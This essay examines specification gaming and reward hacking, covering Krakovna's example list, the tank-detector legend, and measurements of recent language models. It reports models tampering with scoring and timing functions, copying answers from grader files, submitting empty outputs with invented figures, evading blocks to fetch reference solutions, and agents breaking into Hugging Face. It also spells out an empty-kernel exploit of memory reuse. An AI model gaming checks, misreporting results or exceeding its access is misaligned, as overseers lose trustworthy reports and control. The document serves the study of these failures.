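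Krakovna published her list on 2 April 2018. It drew on collections by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others, including the anecdotes that Lehman's group had just posted. It began with 30 examples, and readers could submit more through an online form. When Krakovna looked back on the project in 2019, readers had contributed another 20 and she had spent about ten hours on the list. She gave most of the credit to the people who had found and summarised the examples.

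Krakovna spent ten hours putting 50 examples into a common format, shortening or clarifying some descriptions, and deciding which examples belonged. An example had to be clearly a hack, not just a surprising or suboptimal solution. This rule was for judging relevance rather than accuracy, and the average of 12 minutes per example is seldom enough to check a story against its source.

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the spreadsheet with cases from as late as 2021, has eight columns: the title, a description, a video or image, the authors, the original source, a link to it, the person or list that supplied the example, and a link for that supplier. Its most useful feature is that it records the supplier separately from the original source, which lets readers trace how a story spread.

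The columns also show how uneven the sources are. Many entries cite research papers, and even those submitted anonymously through the form usually name a paper or a talk. One entry at the other extreme describes a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, whose owner rewarded it for speed and penalised it for hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers on its back. The entry has no video, and its source is a tweet that reached the list through a Tumblr blog.

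At least a dozen entries come from Lehman and colleagues. A story that appears in both collections may therefore have only one source.

The list had grown to around 60 examples by April 2020, according to Krakovna and colleagues. A later copy, which someone mistakenly titled *Goal Misgeneralisation*, has 69, the newest from 2023. Goal misgeneralisation is a different failure, in which a system learns the wrong goal even though its training objective was correct. Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*, which has a copy of Krakovna's post from March 2026, describes the list as having "hundreds of examples". The dated counts are far lower, so 69 is the safer figure, although the list may have grown since.

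The 69-entry copy splits each description into the intended goal, the behaviour and the misspecified goal. In the post that Longterm Wiki preserves, Krakovna thanks Peter Vamplew for help with more structured descriptions. In this format, contributors must state what the system was scored on, which makes weak entries easier to spot.

Seven of the 69 entries are about language models, and some fit the inclusion rule better than others. In the clearest fit, a model produced gibberish after being trained only to maximise ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with a reference summary. Two others involve Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened one user and tried to convince another that 16 December 2022 was still in the future. *Goal Misgeneralisation* gives the chatbot's misspecified goal as predicting the most likely next word, but offers no evidence that threats scored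 well by that measure. Both entries look more like ordinary failures than hacks. The entry for Galactica, a Meta model that made up scientific papers, gives the misspecified goal as "Assist scientists in writing papers", which is a purpose rather than a score.

The other three entries describe models that agreed too readily with users, expressed a willingness to seek power, or optimised for negative sentiment. The negative-sentiment entry is confusing because its stated objective is to maximise positive human feedback.

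### The tanks that nobody can trace

The tale of the neural network that learned to detect the weather instead of tanks shows how a story can spread with no source at all. Gwern Branwen and several others looked for the original for more than five years and found only people citing one another. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, the essay that Branwen eventually wrote about the search, collects versions from 1992 onwards. They disagree about almost everything, as these six show:

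| Year told | What the network was supposed to do | What it learned instead |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Find tanks half hidden among trees | Shadows, because the tank pictures came from a sunny day |
| 2002 | Tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks | Picture quality, because the enemy pictures were blurry spy photographs |
| 2008 | Find camouflaged tanks among trees | Cloud, because the tank pictures came from cloudy days |
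| 2011 | Find camouflaged tanks in a forest | Darkness, because a laboratory had developed two rolls of film differently |
| 2012 | Find tanks on an army range | The angle of shadows, because the tanks were only there in the morning |
| 2017 | Tell American tanks from Russian tanks | Brightness, because the American pictures came from a sunny day |

In some versions of the story, the researchers discover their mistake within hours, and in others the network fails in front of military visitors. In the 2002 version, robot tanks start firing wildly on hazy days. One person remembers hearing a version in 1984 that was about pigeons.

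Citations for the story usually trace back to Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI research. He introduced it as a "legend" in a 1992 article with Stuart Dreyfus. He told it again in a book published the same year, in nearly the same words but without the word "legend".

The story most likely began with a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email that Branwen quotes, Fredkin recalls a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, where a speaker explained how a network could learn to detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin said that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without tanks on a cloudy day, and suggested that the network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He does not claim that anyone found out whether this was true.

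Branwen thinks the talk was about work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who developed a system for recognising tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s. If so, Fredkin's suggestion was probably wrong. An early report from their project discusses correcting for brightness with a Laplacian, an operation that compares each point in a picture with its four neighbours:

L = up + down + left + right − 4 × centre.

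Brightening every point by the same amount c leaves L unchanged, because the neighbours add 4c and the centre subtracts 4c. A network that received only L therefore could not sort pictures by their overall brightness. It could still use the edges of shadows, which show up clearly in L, so this rules out only some versions of the tale.

Kanal recalled in 1991 that the system worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, so the team could not publish its results. Branwen suggests that people who heard Fredkin's objection repeated it as fact, and that later tellers invented an ending in which the researchers discovered their mistake. This is plausible, but it relies on Fredkin's memory after 50 years and on a guess about which talk he heard.

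Some people defend the story even if it is false. Neil Fraser wrote in 1998 that its truth "doesn't really matter" because it illustrates a real problem so well. Branwen replies that nobody can learn from a myth how common or serious the problem is, and that engineers who build diagnostic tools need real failures to test them on. Branwen also fears that the story encourages complacency by suggesting that AI systems fail in obvious and amusing ways. Fraser has a point if the aim is only to explain what could go wrong. But most people who tell the story present it as something that did go wrong, and it is worthless as evidence of that.

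One real case comes from Thomas Dietterich, who tells the story himself. His team trained a classifier on photographs of 54 classes of insects. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one class at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day, so they could be used to tell the classes apart. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of the parts of each picture it relied on showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book".

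Branwen also argues that biased data is a smaller worry than a wrong objective, because better data can correct the bias but not the objective. The essay therefore ends with a list of misspecified objectives, many of which Krakovna later used. Some of these have weak sources too. For example, an online username is the only source for a story about a NASA program that produced a plan for a Mars mission that involved killing two-thirds of the crew.

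### A wolf classifier that was bad on purpose

Another popular story is about a network that was supposed to tell wolves from dogs but learned to look for snow. The network was real, but Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained it to rely on snow. They did this in 2016 to test LIME, a tool that shows which parts of an input influenced a classifier's decision, and asked people whether they trusted the network. After seeing LIME's explanations, almost all the participants worked out that it was relying on snow, and their trust in it dropped.

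By June 2017 the writer Evgeniy Nikolaychuk was describing the experiment as a case of a network that had simply learned the wrong thing. Branwen caught the error by reading the paper that Nikolaychuk cited. The error matters because the experiment is evidence that people can spot a faulty classifier if they have the right tool, not that classifiers pick up this fault by accident. Dietterich's insect example is evidence that they do.

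### How the boat story changed

The CoastRunners boat story has a dated first-hand account and a video, but people have still changed it when retelling it. The 2020 post by Krakovna and colleagues cites OpenAI as its source but describes the game's own points as a shaping reward, and Branwen's list also calls the points reward-shaping.

The change alters what the researchers appear to have done wrong. In OpenAI's account, they relied on a score that somebody else had designed for human players, whereas the 2020 account makes it sound as if they had added a bonus of their own that backfired. Krakovna's original spreadsheet avoided this problem because its entry mentions only an agent that goes in a circle and hits the same targets instead of finishing.

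In the 2025 speech that reduced the three targets to a single barrel, Clark also said the boat set itself on fire so that it could run over the barrel again. In the 2016 post, the boat repeatedly catches fire but still gets a high score. The change makes the boat seem more determined.

Curated databases also contain errors. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, lists the CoastRunners boat as a problem that occurred after deployment, although OpenAI described an internal benchmark. A test copy of the database has an entry called *Incident 65*, which describes CoastRunners as a plane racing game in which the AI "flew circles around an island", but the video shows a boat. Whoever wrote the entry had probably read OpenAI's post or a summary of it, because they correctly reported that the AI scored 20% more points than human players.

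Time alone does not explain these changes. Broadview Press's *Case Study* (2025), a teaching text from the same year as Clark's speech, keeps the secluded lagoon, the reappearing targets, the fire and the 20% figure. It also correctly describes the game's points as a proxy for winning.

### Which checks catch which errors?

Each kind of evidence protects against different mistakes:

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
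|---|---|---|
| A first-hand teller | Events that never happened | Faulty memory |
| The original paper | Changed details and motives | Episodes that the paper left out |
| A video | Wrong descriptions of the behaviour | What the score was and why the exploit worked |
| The code | A wrong explanation of the cause | How the researchers reacted |
| Dated versions | Lost caveats and copying errors | Mistakes in the earliest version |

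Citing the original paper prevents mistakes only if somebody reads it. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* describes the bicycle agent as circling the goal, and *Specification Gaming Examples* repeats the sentence almost word for word. In Randløv and Alstrøm's account, the bicycle circled its starting point. The 69-entry copy still contains the mistake, next to the title of their paper.

The Lego block story has also changed in retelling. Popov and colleagues, as quoted by Branwen, explain that the arm flipped the brick because it earned a grasping reward "calculated with the wrong reference point". Branwen summarizes this as the arm knocking the blocks over. Krakovna and colleagues do not mention grasping, and add that the reward applied only when the arm was not touching the block. These could all be loose descriptions of the same formula, but anyone repeating the experiment would need to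 know which is right.

Sometimes the cited paper doesn't contain the story. *Specification Gaming Examples* gives Feldt's 1998 paper as the original source for the aircraft brake and Cheney's 2013 paper for the soft robots that bounced off the floor. Neither paper mentions the exploit, so the citations prove only that the experiments took place. The story of the vibrating soccer player can be traced only to a 1999 paper by other researchers, and the 69-entry copy gets David Andre's name wrong.

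Video would settle only some of these disagreements. Readers can use OpenAI's video to correct the details about the plane and the single barrel, but not to find out who designed the points. The Q\*bert video might show whether the agent loses a life when it jumps, if the number of lives is visible on screen.

Resolving disagreements about causes usually requires the code. Lehman and colleagues attribute the twitching swimmers' speed to the simulator's method of advancing time. Danny Hillis, whom Branwen quotes, remembered early walking machines that exploited an obscure rounding error in the computer's arithmetic hardware. These may be two separate exploits or two explanations of one, and it is hard to tell without the original program and machine. The robot arm that moved the table is much easier to check because the report on GitHub gives the exact version of the exercise, FetchPush-v0.

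Comparing dated versions can reveal errors that no single version would. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes an agent that made a key reappear in the game Montezuma's Revenge, with a warning that this might be an intentional feature. The 69-entry copy keeps the story but not the warning, just as Dreyfus dropped the word "legend". The older copy also has an entry about a game in which creatures gained energy by suffocating themselves. The later copy's entry still has "suffocation" in its title but describes creatures that ate their offspring. That behaviour comes from a separate 1994 simulation, which has its own entry further down the list.

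## What can a collection of anecdotes prove?

A collection of anecdotes can prove that specification gaming happens and show that it takes many forms. It cannot show that gaming is common, because that requires knowing how many experiments were run in total. It also cannot show that gaming will be dangerous in stronger systems, because that depends on facts that the old experiments could not provide.

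### One sound case proves that gaming happens

A case of specification gaming is sound if the system scored well, the designer wanted something else, and the unwanted behaviour produced the score. The CoastRunners boat meets all three conditions, and it would still be a case of gaming even if every other entry on Krakovna's list were wrong.

Doctors face a similar question when a patient falls ill after taking a new drug. They usually rank anecdotes among the weakest kinds of evidence, but Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, argue that a single report can sometimes prove that the drug was the cause. One example is a urinary stone composed almost entirely of the drug triamterene. A stone that contains only a little triamterene is much weaker evidence, because the drug may have settled on a stone that was already there. They add that even after a definitive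 report, researchers need separate studies to estimate the size of the risk.

Some exploits leave conclusive evidence of their cause. If a program deleted the files that held the correct answers, nobody needs a statistical study to explain its perfect scores. Doctors can sometimes confirm that a drug caused a reaction by giving it to the patient again, a test called rechallenge, but only when it is ethical. Programmers can run a similar test whenever they like by putting a bug back into a simulator and rerunning the experiment, provided that the code still exists.

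Showing that gaming takes many forms requires more than one case, but how much the cases differ matters more than how many there are. Fifty falling towers would all be examples of one form. The documented cases include faults in a scoring formula, physics code, the order of test data, an opponent's software and a human judge's view of a robot hand. Each new kind of fault adds to the number of forms known to exist, and finding more experiments that went well would not reduce that number.

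### Fifty cases out of how many experiments?

Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no formal proof, but say the diversity of their stories highlights "how common and widespread such surprising results are in practice". Diversity can't show that. Let N be the number of experiments in which gaming could have occurred, p the share in which it did, and q the chance that a gamed experiment ends up on a list. The expected number of entries is

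n = N × p × q,

so the rate of gaming is p = n/(Nq). For a list of 50 cases:

| Experiments (N) | Chance that a case reaches the list (q) | Rate of gaming (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Certain | 1 in 100 |
| 50 million | Certain | 1 in a million |
| 50 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

Nobody knows N or q for the published lists, so all four rates are compatible with the same 50 stories. The lists could make gaming look more or less common than it is.

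It also isn't obvious what to count. The Q\*bert study found the blinking platforms in one of eight games, but in 8 of 30 plays by the network that had learned the trick. The first figure matters to someone choosing a benchmark, and the second to someone using that network.

A field in which most people have a story to tell may still have a low rate. Suppose that a researcher runs 1,000 experiments in a career and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing an exploit. The chance of seeing at least one is

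1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The 90 submissions that Lehman's group received would be more informative if the organisers had also counted the people who read the call and had nothing to send. That would still only give the share of researchers with an anecdote. To estimate how often experiments produce one, the organisers would also need to ask how many experiments each researcher had run.

### Which stories people tell

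People are more likely to repeat a funny story. Krakovna thinks her list caught on partly because it is fun to read about AI cheating in unexpected ways. Humor therefore affects the mix of reported cases as well as their number. If 50 of 1,000 gamed experiments are amusing, and researchers report 40% of those but only 2% of the 950 dull ones, the list will contain 20 amusing cases and 19 dull ones. A reader would conclude that about half of all gaming is amusing, when the true figure is 5%.

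The less striking exploits may matter more. If an exploit makes a score slightly too high without causing bizarre behaviour, researchers can easily miss it, and those who notice it have little reason to present it at a conference.

Lists can also mix accidents with deliberate demonstrations. The wolf classifier that looked for snow was a deliberate demonstration, although people retell it as an accident. More recently, researchers told language models to play chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and some altered the board in their favour. Such a demonstration proves that the behaviour is possible. But the researchers chose an opponent that was almost impossible to beat honestly, so the case doesn't belong in the same count as an exploit that surprised someone studying memory or mutation.

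### The comparison with ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2025) criticises the use of anecdotes in research on AI scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people do not want. It compares this research with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". Researchers recorded such feats without asking how often they would happen by chance.

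A rough calculation shows why they should have asked. With 132 signs, there are 17,424 ordered pairs (132²). A chimpanzee that made 50 random pairs a day for 1,000 days would produce each pair about three times on average. Some would happen to fit whatever was in front of the animal, and an enthusiastic observer would remember those.

Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, instead recorded every interaction that another chimpanzee, Nim, had with his trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. Nim may also have learned simply to keep signing until a treat arrived, which Summerfield and colleagues compare to reward hacking. If they are right, this was a case of specification gaming, because the trainers wanted language but rewarded signs.

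Summerfield and colleagues see the same weakness in a famous story about GPT-4. The model reportedly tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and falsely claimed to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf. In the chess study, the researchers included unexpected moves in their definition of a hack because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but it might also just have been playing badly.

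This casts little doubt on the older cases of gaming. Summerfield and colleagues themselves cite the large literature on specification gaming as one reason to think that scheming is possible. A claim of scheming is about what a system knows and intends, which is harder to check than whether a boat finished a race. But their criticism applies fully to anyone who uses a list of gaming cases to argue that gaming is common.

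Defenders of anecdotes can reply that a single example is useful when the worry is a worst case, because it proves the behavior is possible. Summerfield and colleagues answer with a tennis player who wrongly calls an opponent's serve out. One bad call could be cheating or a mistake, and we would need a pattern of bad calls to know whether to expect more. That is a good answer for a single odd transcript, but a weaker one for an exploit that a search has kept through many rounds of training, because the search has tested it repeatedly.

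Another reply is that AI systems improve quickly and chimpanzees do not, so waiting for perfect studies has a downside. Summerfield and colleagues concede that the comparison fails on this point. They accept that researchers should sometimes publish cursory reports early, but think the field has favoured speed too much.

The hardest disagreement is about whether the possibility of catastrophe should lead people to treat any sign of scheming as evidence and take precautions. Summerfield and colleagues rightly object that the importance of an outcome should not change anyone's assessment of the evidence, but people can reasonably prepare for things they consider unlikely. If a precaution costs $1 and would prevent a $1,000 loss, it is worth taking whenever the chance of that loss is above 0.1%. Somebody still has to argue that the chance is that high, and an anecdote doesn't provide an estimate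 unless we know how many cases it was drawn from.

### How medical anecdotes turned out

Doctors have used anecdotes as warnings for decades, and a few have gone back to count how many were right. In *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, Venning (1982) checked whether reactions first reported in four leading journals in 1963 had been confirmed 18 years later.

| Outcome of the 1963 anecdotal reports | Number |
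|---|---|
| Convincing when published | 28 |
| Not convincing when published, but verified later | 7 |
| Not convincing when published, and still unverified | 12 |
| Total | 47 |

Of the 47 reports, 35 (74%) were clearly correct. Of the 19 that were not convincing at first, 12 remained unverified, though some of those may have described real but extremely rare reactions. The convincing reports had more evidence than an illness that followed a drug. In some, the patient reacted again to a second dose. In others, the reaction was immediate, occurred where the drug was given, or followed from the drug's known effects.

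In a later study, published in 2006, Yoon Loke and colleagues found much less follow-up of 63 suspected reactions from published case reports. Almost six years after publication of the case reports, 52 of the suspected reactions had received no detailed evaluation, and controlled studies supported only three. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, repeat these figures and describe a similar result for 56 newer suspicions, which researchers had found by searching databases of reports from doctors and patients. They found no study confirming any of the 56, and for one, a later study had found no link between the drugs and harm to pregnancies.

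In most cases nobody had checked the alarms, so these figures don't mean that they were false. The figures differ from Venning's partly because Venning accepted a report that was convincing in itself, whereas Loke's team looked for later studies. Loke and colleagues also explain that the databases record how many people reported a reaction but not how many took the drug, so they lack a denominator, as do lists of AI failures.

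Russmann (2006), in *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions do what they are supposed to do*, objected that Loke's team had judged case reports by the wrong standard. Case reports are meant to raise suspicions with little effort, and Russmann thought problems arise when people expect proof or an estimate of risk from them. Venning (1983), in *Identification of adverse reactions to new drugs. III*, supports Russmann, finding that the first alerts to 18 important reactions were almost always anecdotes.

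Both sides can be right because they measure different things. Nearly every important reaction could begin as an anecdote even if most anecdotes led to no important finding. Likewise, if researchers first learned of a serious kind of gaming from an odd story, that would not make the next odd story serious.

Venning's cases also show when more anecdotes stop helping. In 1963 doctors suspected that oral contraceptives could cause heart attacks and, separately, hair loss. Both conditions are common in people who take no contraceptives, so another case proves little. A study verified the link with heart attacks after seven years, and controlled studies brought it general acceptance after 13. The link with hair loss was still unverified in 1982, despite further reports. A language model's wrong answers pose the same problem. Models often make mistakes without gaming a test, so a hundred more transcripts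 of wrong answers would not show that a model was gaming its test unless somebody compared them with its answers when gaming could not raise its score.

### Do fifty loopholes show that patching doesn't scale?

Krakovna argued in 2019 that a long list of examples makes it easier to see than a single example does that closing loopholes one at a time does not scale. People who hear about one case tend to say that the designer could just have closed the loophole, which can seem obvious in hindsight, but fifty loopholes seem much less obvious.

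Simple arithmetic seems to support her. Suppose a designer has a 95% chance of foreseeing and closing any given loophole. If a task has fifty loopholes and the chances are independent, the probability that the designer closes them all is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

But the fifty examples came from dozens of separate projects, and no single designer had to fix them all. A defender of patching could argue that the list shows engineers learning their trade, since most of the teams found the fault, fixed it and finished their experiment. Ofria needed only two fixes. Some fixes also work for a whole class of problems. Anyone can randomise the order of test data, and a potential-based reward keeps an agent from gaining by going in circles in any task where the underlying reward is sound.

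The weak point in this defence is that researchers can patch and report only the exploits they notice. If they noticed 60 out of 100 exploits and patched all 60, the published record would show that every reported exploit had been fixed, while 40 remained in place. Patching after the event also works only if the first failure does little harm. A simulated creature falling over did little harm, but an engineer may not get a second attempt with a system that controls something valuable.

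Hindsight bias makes it hard to say how many of these loopholes a careful designer would have caught beforehand. Someone could test this by gathering the scoring functions from 100 experiments, half of which had produced gaming, and asking engineers to pick out the faulty half without seeing the results. Guessing would classify about 50 of the 100 correctly, so if experienced engineers did little better, that would be strong evidence against relying on designers to foresee loopholes.

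Without such a test, Krakovna's argument works best against people who think that only careless designers have this problem. It doesn't show that patching fails as systems grow more capable. To show that, somebody would have to track one kind of system as it became more capable and count the new exploits that appeared after each round of fixes.

### What the danger argument needs besides the list

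To get from a circling boat to a dangerous AI system, an argument needs at least four premises:

1. People will still give stronger systems flawed objectives.
2. Stronger systems will find and use the flaws.
3. Some of the resulting behaviour will cause serious harm outside a test.
4. Nobody will notice and stop it in time.

Suppose someone gives these premises probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, each assuming the earlier ones are true. Their product is about 9.5%. The list of old cases is good evidence for the first premise, but even if it made that premise certain, the product would rise only to 10.5%. Someone else with the same list who gave all four premises 0.9 would get about 66%. The two people disagree about the later premises, on which the old cases have little bearing.

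Evidence about recent models is more directly relevant. Rogero describes mixed results on whether more capable models reward hack more often, but finds that their hacks have become more sophisticated, progressing from simple exploits to coordinated cyberattacks. An attack on someone else's computers causes harm outside the test.

In 2022 Alex Turner, a safety researcher, disputed another step in the argument from reward to danger, arguing that training a system with reward does not, in general, make it want reward. Reward strengthens whatever processes in the system led to it. If a person rewards a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin, the reward strengthens the robot's processing at those moments, which concerns rubbish and bins. The robot need not come to care about the button. Selecting for something also need not produce a system that pursues it. Natural selection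 favoured genes that spread, but humans do not spend their lives trying to spread their genes.

Turner's argument undermines one lesson of the old cases, that a system trained on a score will naturally try to seize control of the score, without disputing the cases themselves. The boat didn't need to want points to keep turning in the lagoon, since turning there had earned them during training, and a falling tower wanted nothing at all. The distinction matters for danger because a system with a habit should repeat it mainly in familiar situations, whereas a system that wanted reward might look for new ways to get it anywhere, including by tampering with whatever computes it.

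Turner's argument was about one family of learning algorithms, and the forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* notes that Gwern Branwen disagreed, arguing that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do make reward their target. Turner now considers a reward-seeking system more likely than in 2022. Language models have already been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen their existing reasoning about reward. Turner still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a reward-seeking system spontaneously.

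A commenter on Turner's 2025 essay accepts that current evidence counts against pure reward-seekers, but thinks training might still turn capable systems into partial "fitness-seekers". The commenter argues that if models become ever more determined to complete a task at all costs, the dangers would be much like those of a system that wanted reward for its own sake, but adds that this trend may not continue, since it might not be hard to train away. Researchers would have to test that on the models themselves, for example by letting them choose between finishing a task and receiving the reward for it.

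## Is gaming in today's models still found by accident, and how often does it occur?

Researchers still find gaming by accident, mostly while measuring what a model can do. In deliberate tests, the rate ranges from zero to more than 80%, depending on the model, the task and what the testers count as gaming.

### Cheating on a test of something else

METR found some of the best-known recent cases while estimating how long a task AI models can complete. Its measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time. In 2025 METR tested OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering, and estimated its time horizon at about an hour and a half. According to OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, METR also detected reward hacking in roughly 1% of all task attempts.

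That average hid large differences between tasks. In one task from RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research problems, o3 had to speed up an operation on a graphics processor. It tampered with the scoring function in 5 of 24 runs (21%), for example by replacing the timing functions so that they recorded a tiny runtime. In a fuller count that June, METR found gaming in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on RE-Bench, but in only 8 of 1,087 (0.7%) on HCAST, a larger set of software tasks. Testing on HCAST alone could therefore have suggested that o3 hardly ever cheats.

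METR scores a successful hack as a failure. By June 2026 that choice could decide the result. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. It calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
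| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Counting a hack as a failure may underrate a model that could have solved the task without hacking, and discarding the hacks left no data for several of the long tasks.

METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) describes how staff looked for reward hacking. They searched existing runs for anomalous scores and for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", had a model classify some transcripts, and read every suspected hack by hand. The dataset has 103 unprompted examples of reward hacking among 10,919 transcripts. This 0.9% share is a poor estimate of how often models reward hack, because staff had told the model to misbehave in about 1,500 of the runs and had searched hardest where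 they expected to find something. METR warns against reading the frequencies as a base rate.

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI noticed only a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). METR later investigated the incident.

### Fast programs that did nothing

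In February 2025 the company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that rewrote machine-learning code as CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics processors. Like GenProg, it used an evolutionary algorithm, but with language models proposing the edits. Sakana reported kernels 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions.

Some of those kernels were bogus because the system had found a memory fault in the evaluation code that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, credits a Twitter user who examined the kernels with discovering the problem. Sakana admitted the fault after outsiders failed to verify its speed-ups, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025). The company's technical report (corresponding author Lange) had called the archive of results "A Verified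 CUDA Kernel Dataset".

Sakana tested its system on KernelBench, a public benchmark. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists common ways of gaming it, including a kernel that does nothing and relies on the test reusing memory. A simple version would work like this:

1. The test runs the original program, which writes the correct output to a block of memory.
2. The test keeps a copy for comparison and releases the block.
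3. The new kernel asks for space for its own output, receives the same block and writes nothing to it.
4. The test reads the block, finds the old answer still there and passes the kernel.

An empty kernel also runs very fast. If the original takes 1 millisecond and the empty one takes 0.01, the test records a hundredfold speed-up. Other models wrote a real kernel but never called it, and used an existing library instead.

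The AI company Poolside caught a similar problem sooner because its staff distrusted a good result. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe arriving on a Monday to find that a model in training had risen 20% over the weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark built from real software projects. Its score of about 64% would have put it first on the leaderboard, above much bigger models, but no other benchmark showed the jump.

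The task files turned out to contain each project's version history, including the later change that fixed the bug. The agent searched the history and found the reference solution. After staff removed it, agents tried to download the project from GitHub, and when staff blocked GitHub, agents looked in package registries and web archives. Poolside could not block the whole web because many benchmark tasks need web access.

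In one case that was hard to judge, an agent with a graphics task found a similar program on its author's website and took inspiration from it without copying it directly. Adams and colleagues would not dismiss this as cheating, because relating new problems to solved ones is a large part of software engineering.

### Measurements from before the language models

Researchers were already measuring the effects of bad rewards in simpler systems. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built environments for traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. They trained agents on deliberately flawed rewards and varied the agents' capability, for instance by changing network size or training length. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the true one, and in some cases the true reward fell abruptly once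 capability passed a threshold.

In the traffic environment, one flawed reward was average speed, when the real aim was short journeys. Larger networks learned to hold back cars joining the motorway so that those already on it could keep moving fast. The experiment shows that more capable models can do more harm when the reward is wrong. It doesn't show how often designers get rewards wrong, because the researchers chose the flaws.

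Booth and colleagues confirmed in computer experiments that a reward function can be overfitted to one learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works worse with another (*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, 2023). They also found signs of this overfitting when they watched experts design rewards by trial and error. The experts tended to judge how good each action was on its own, although a learning algorithm maximises the total reward over a run. The CoastRunners targets look sensible when judged one at a time.

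### How often language models take a shortcut

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models realistic tasks that they could complete honestly or by a shortcut. Each model received 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of up to seven tasks, in which later tasks depended on the results of earlier ones. Software logged every command and file access, then applied fixed rules to identify exploits.

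One task was to find certain records in a server log, which takes about eight steps when done honestly. In one run, o3 listed the folder's contents, noticed a file meant for the grader and copied the answers from it in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero was supposed to train a predictive model. It read the checking script, inferred that the script never loaded the model, and submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures.

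Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for R1-Zero. The most useful comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, whose rate was 0.6%. The two models share an architecture and their initial training on text, but R1-Zero was then trained with reinforcement learning, while V3's later training relied mainly on example answers. Thaman treats the gap as strong evidence of an association rather than a cause, because the later training stages also differed in other ways.

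The 0.6% cannot be a share of 75 runs, since a single exploit would already make 1.3%. It does fit a count of individual tasks. If there were five chains of each length from one to seven, they contained

5 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7) = 140 tasks,

or 180 with the separate ones. One exploit in 180 is 0.6%, and 25 in 180 is 13.9%. If that is how the rates were calculated, V3's figure rests on one exploit. A gap between 1 and 25 is still unlikely to be chance, but the lowest rates are imprecise. Even no exploits in 180 independent tasks would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3/180, or 1.7%.

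Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested the effect of reinforcement learning on more models. They used eight settings, including the one with the empty task file. In another, a model acting as a salesperson could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. They compared four models with versions that developers had trained further in reasoning. The further-trained version gamed more in every pair, by 32% to 170%. These increases are relative, so a gaming rate of 20% would rise to between 26% and 54%.

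The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which fits with much of the training having used coding problems. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability more than a greater tendency to cheat, since several of the earlier models struggled to make progress in the more complicated settings and so had less chance to cheat.

Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting where more effort reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning.

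Rogero describes an experiment that bears more directly on whether training makes a model care about its reward. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, trained o3 further on the preferences of users, developers and the grading program, then tested it in cases where the grader's preferences conflicted with human instructions. Versions of o3 from later in training followed the grader more often. This counts somewhat against Turner's prediction, although favouring the grader in a constructed conflict doesn't show that a model seeks reward everywhere.

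### Planted loopholes

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) deliberately put loopholes into 21 text games so that software could detect with certainty when a model used one. A model could read a hidden file with the solution, exploit a bug in the game's code, read its opponent's instructions or edit the text that its opponent saw. Twelve models each played five sets of three games in every environment. Their hack rates ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, with an average of 17.2%.

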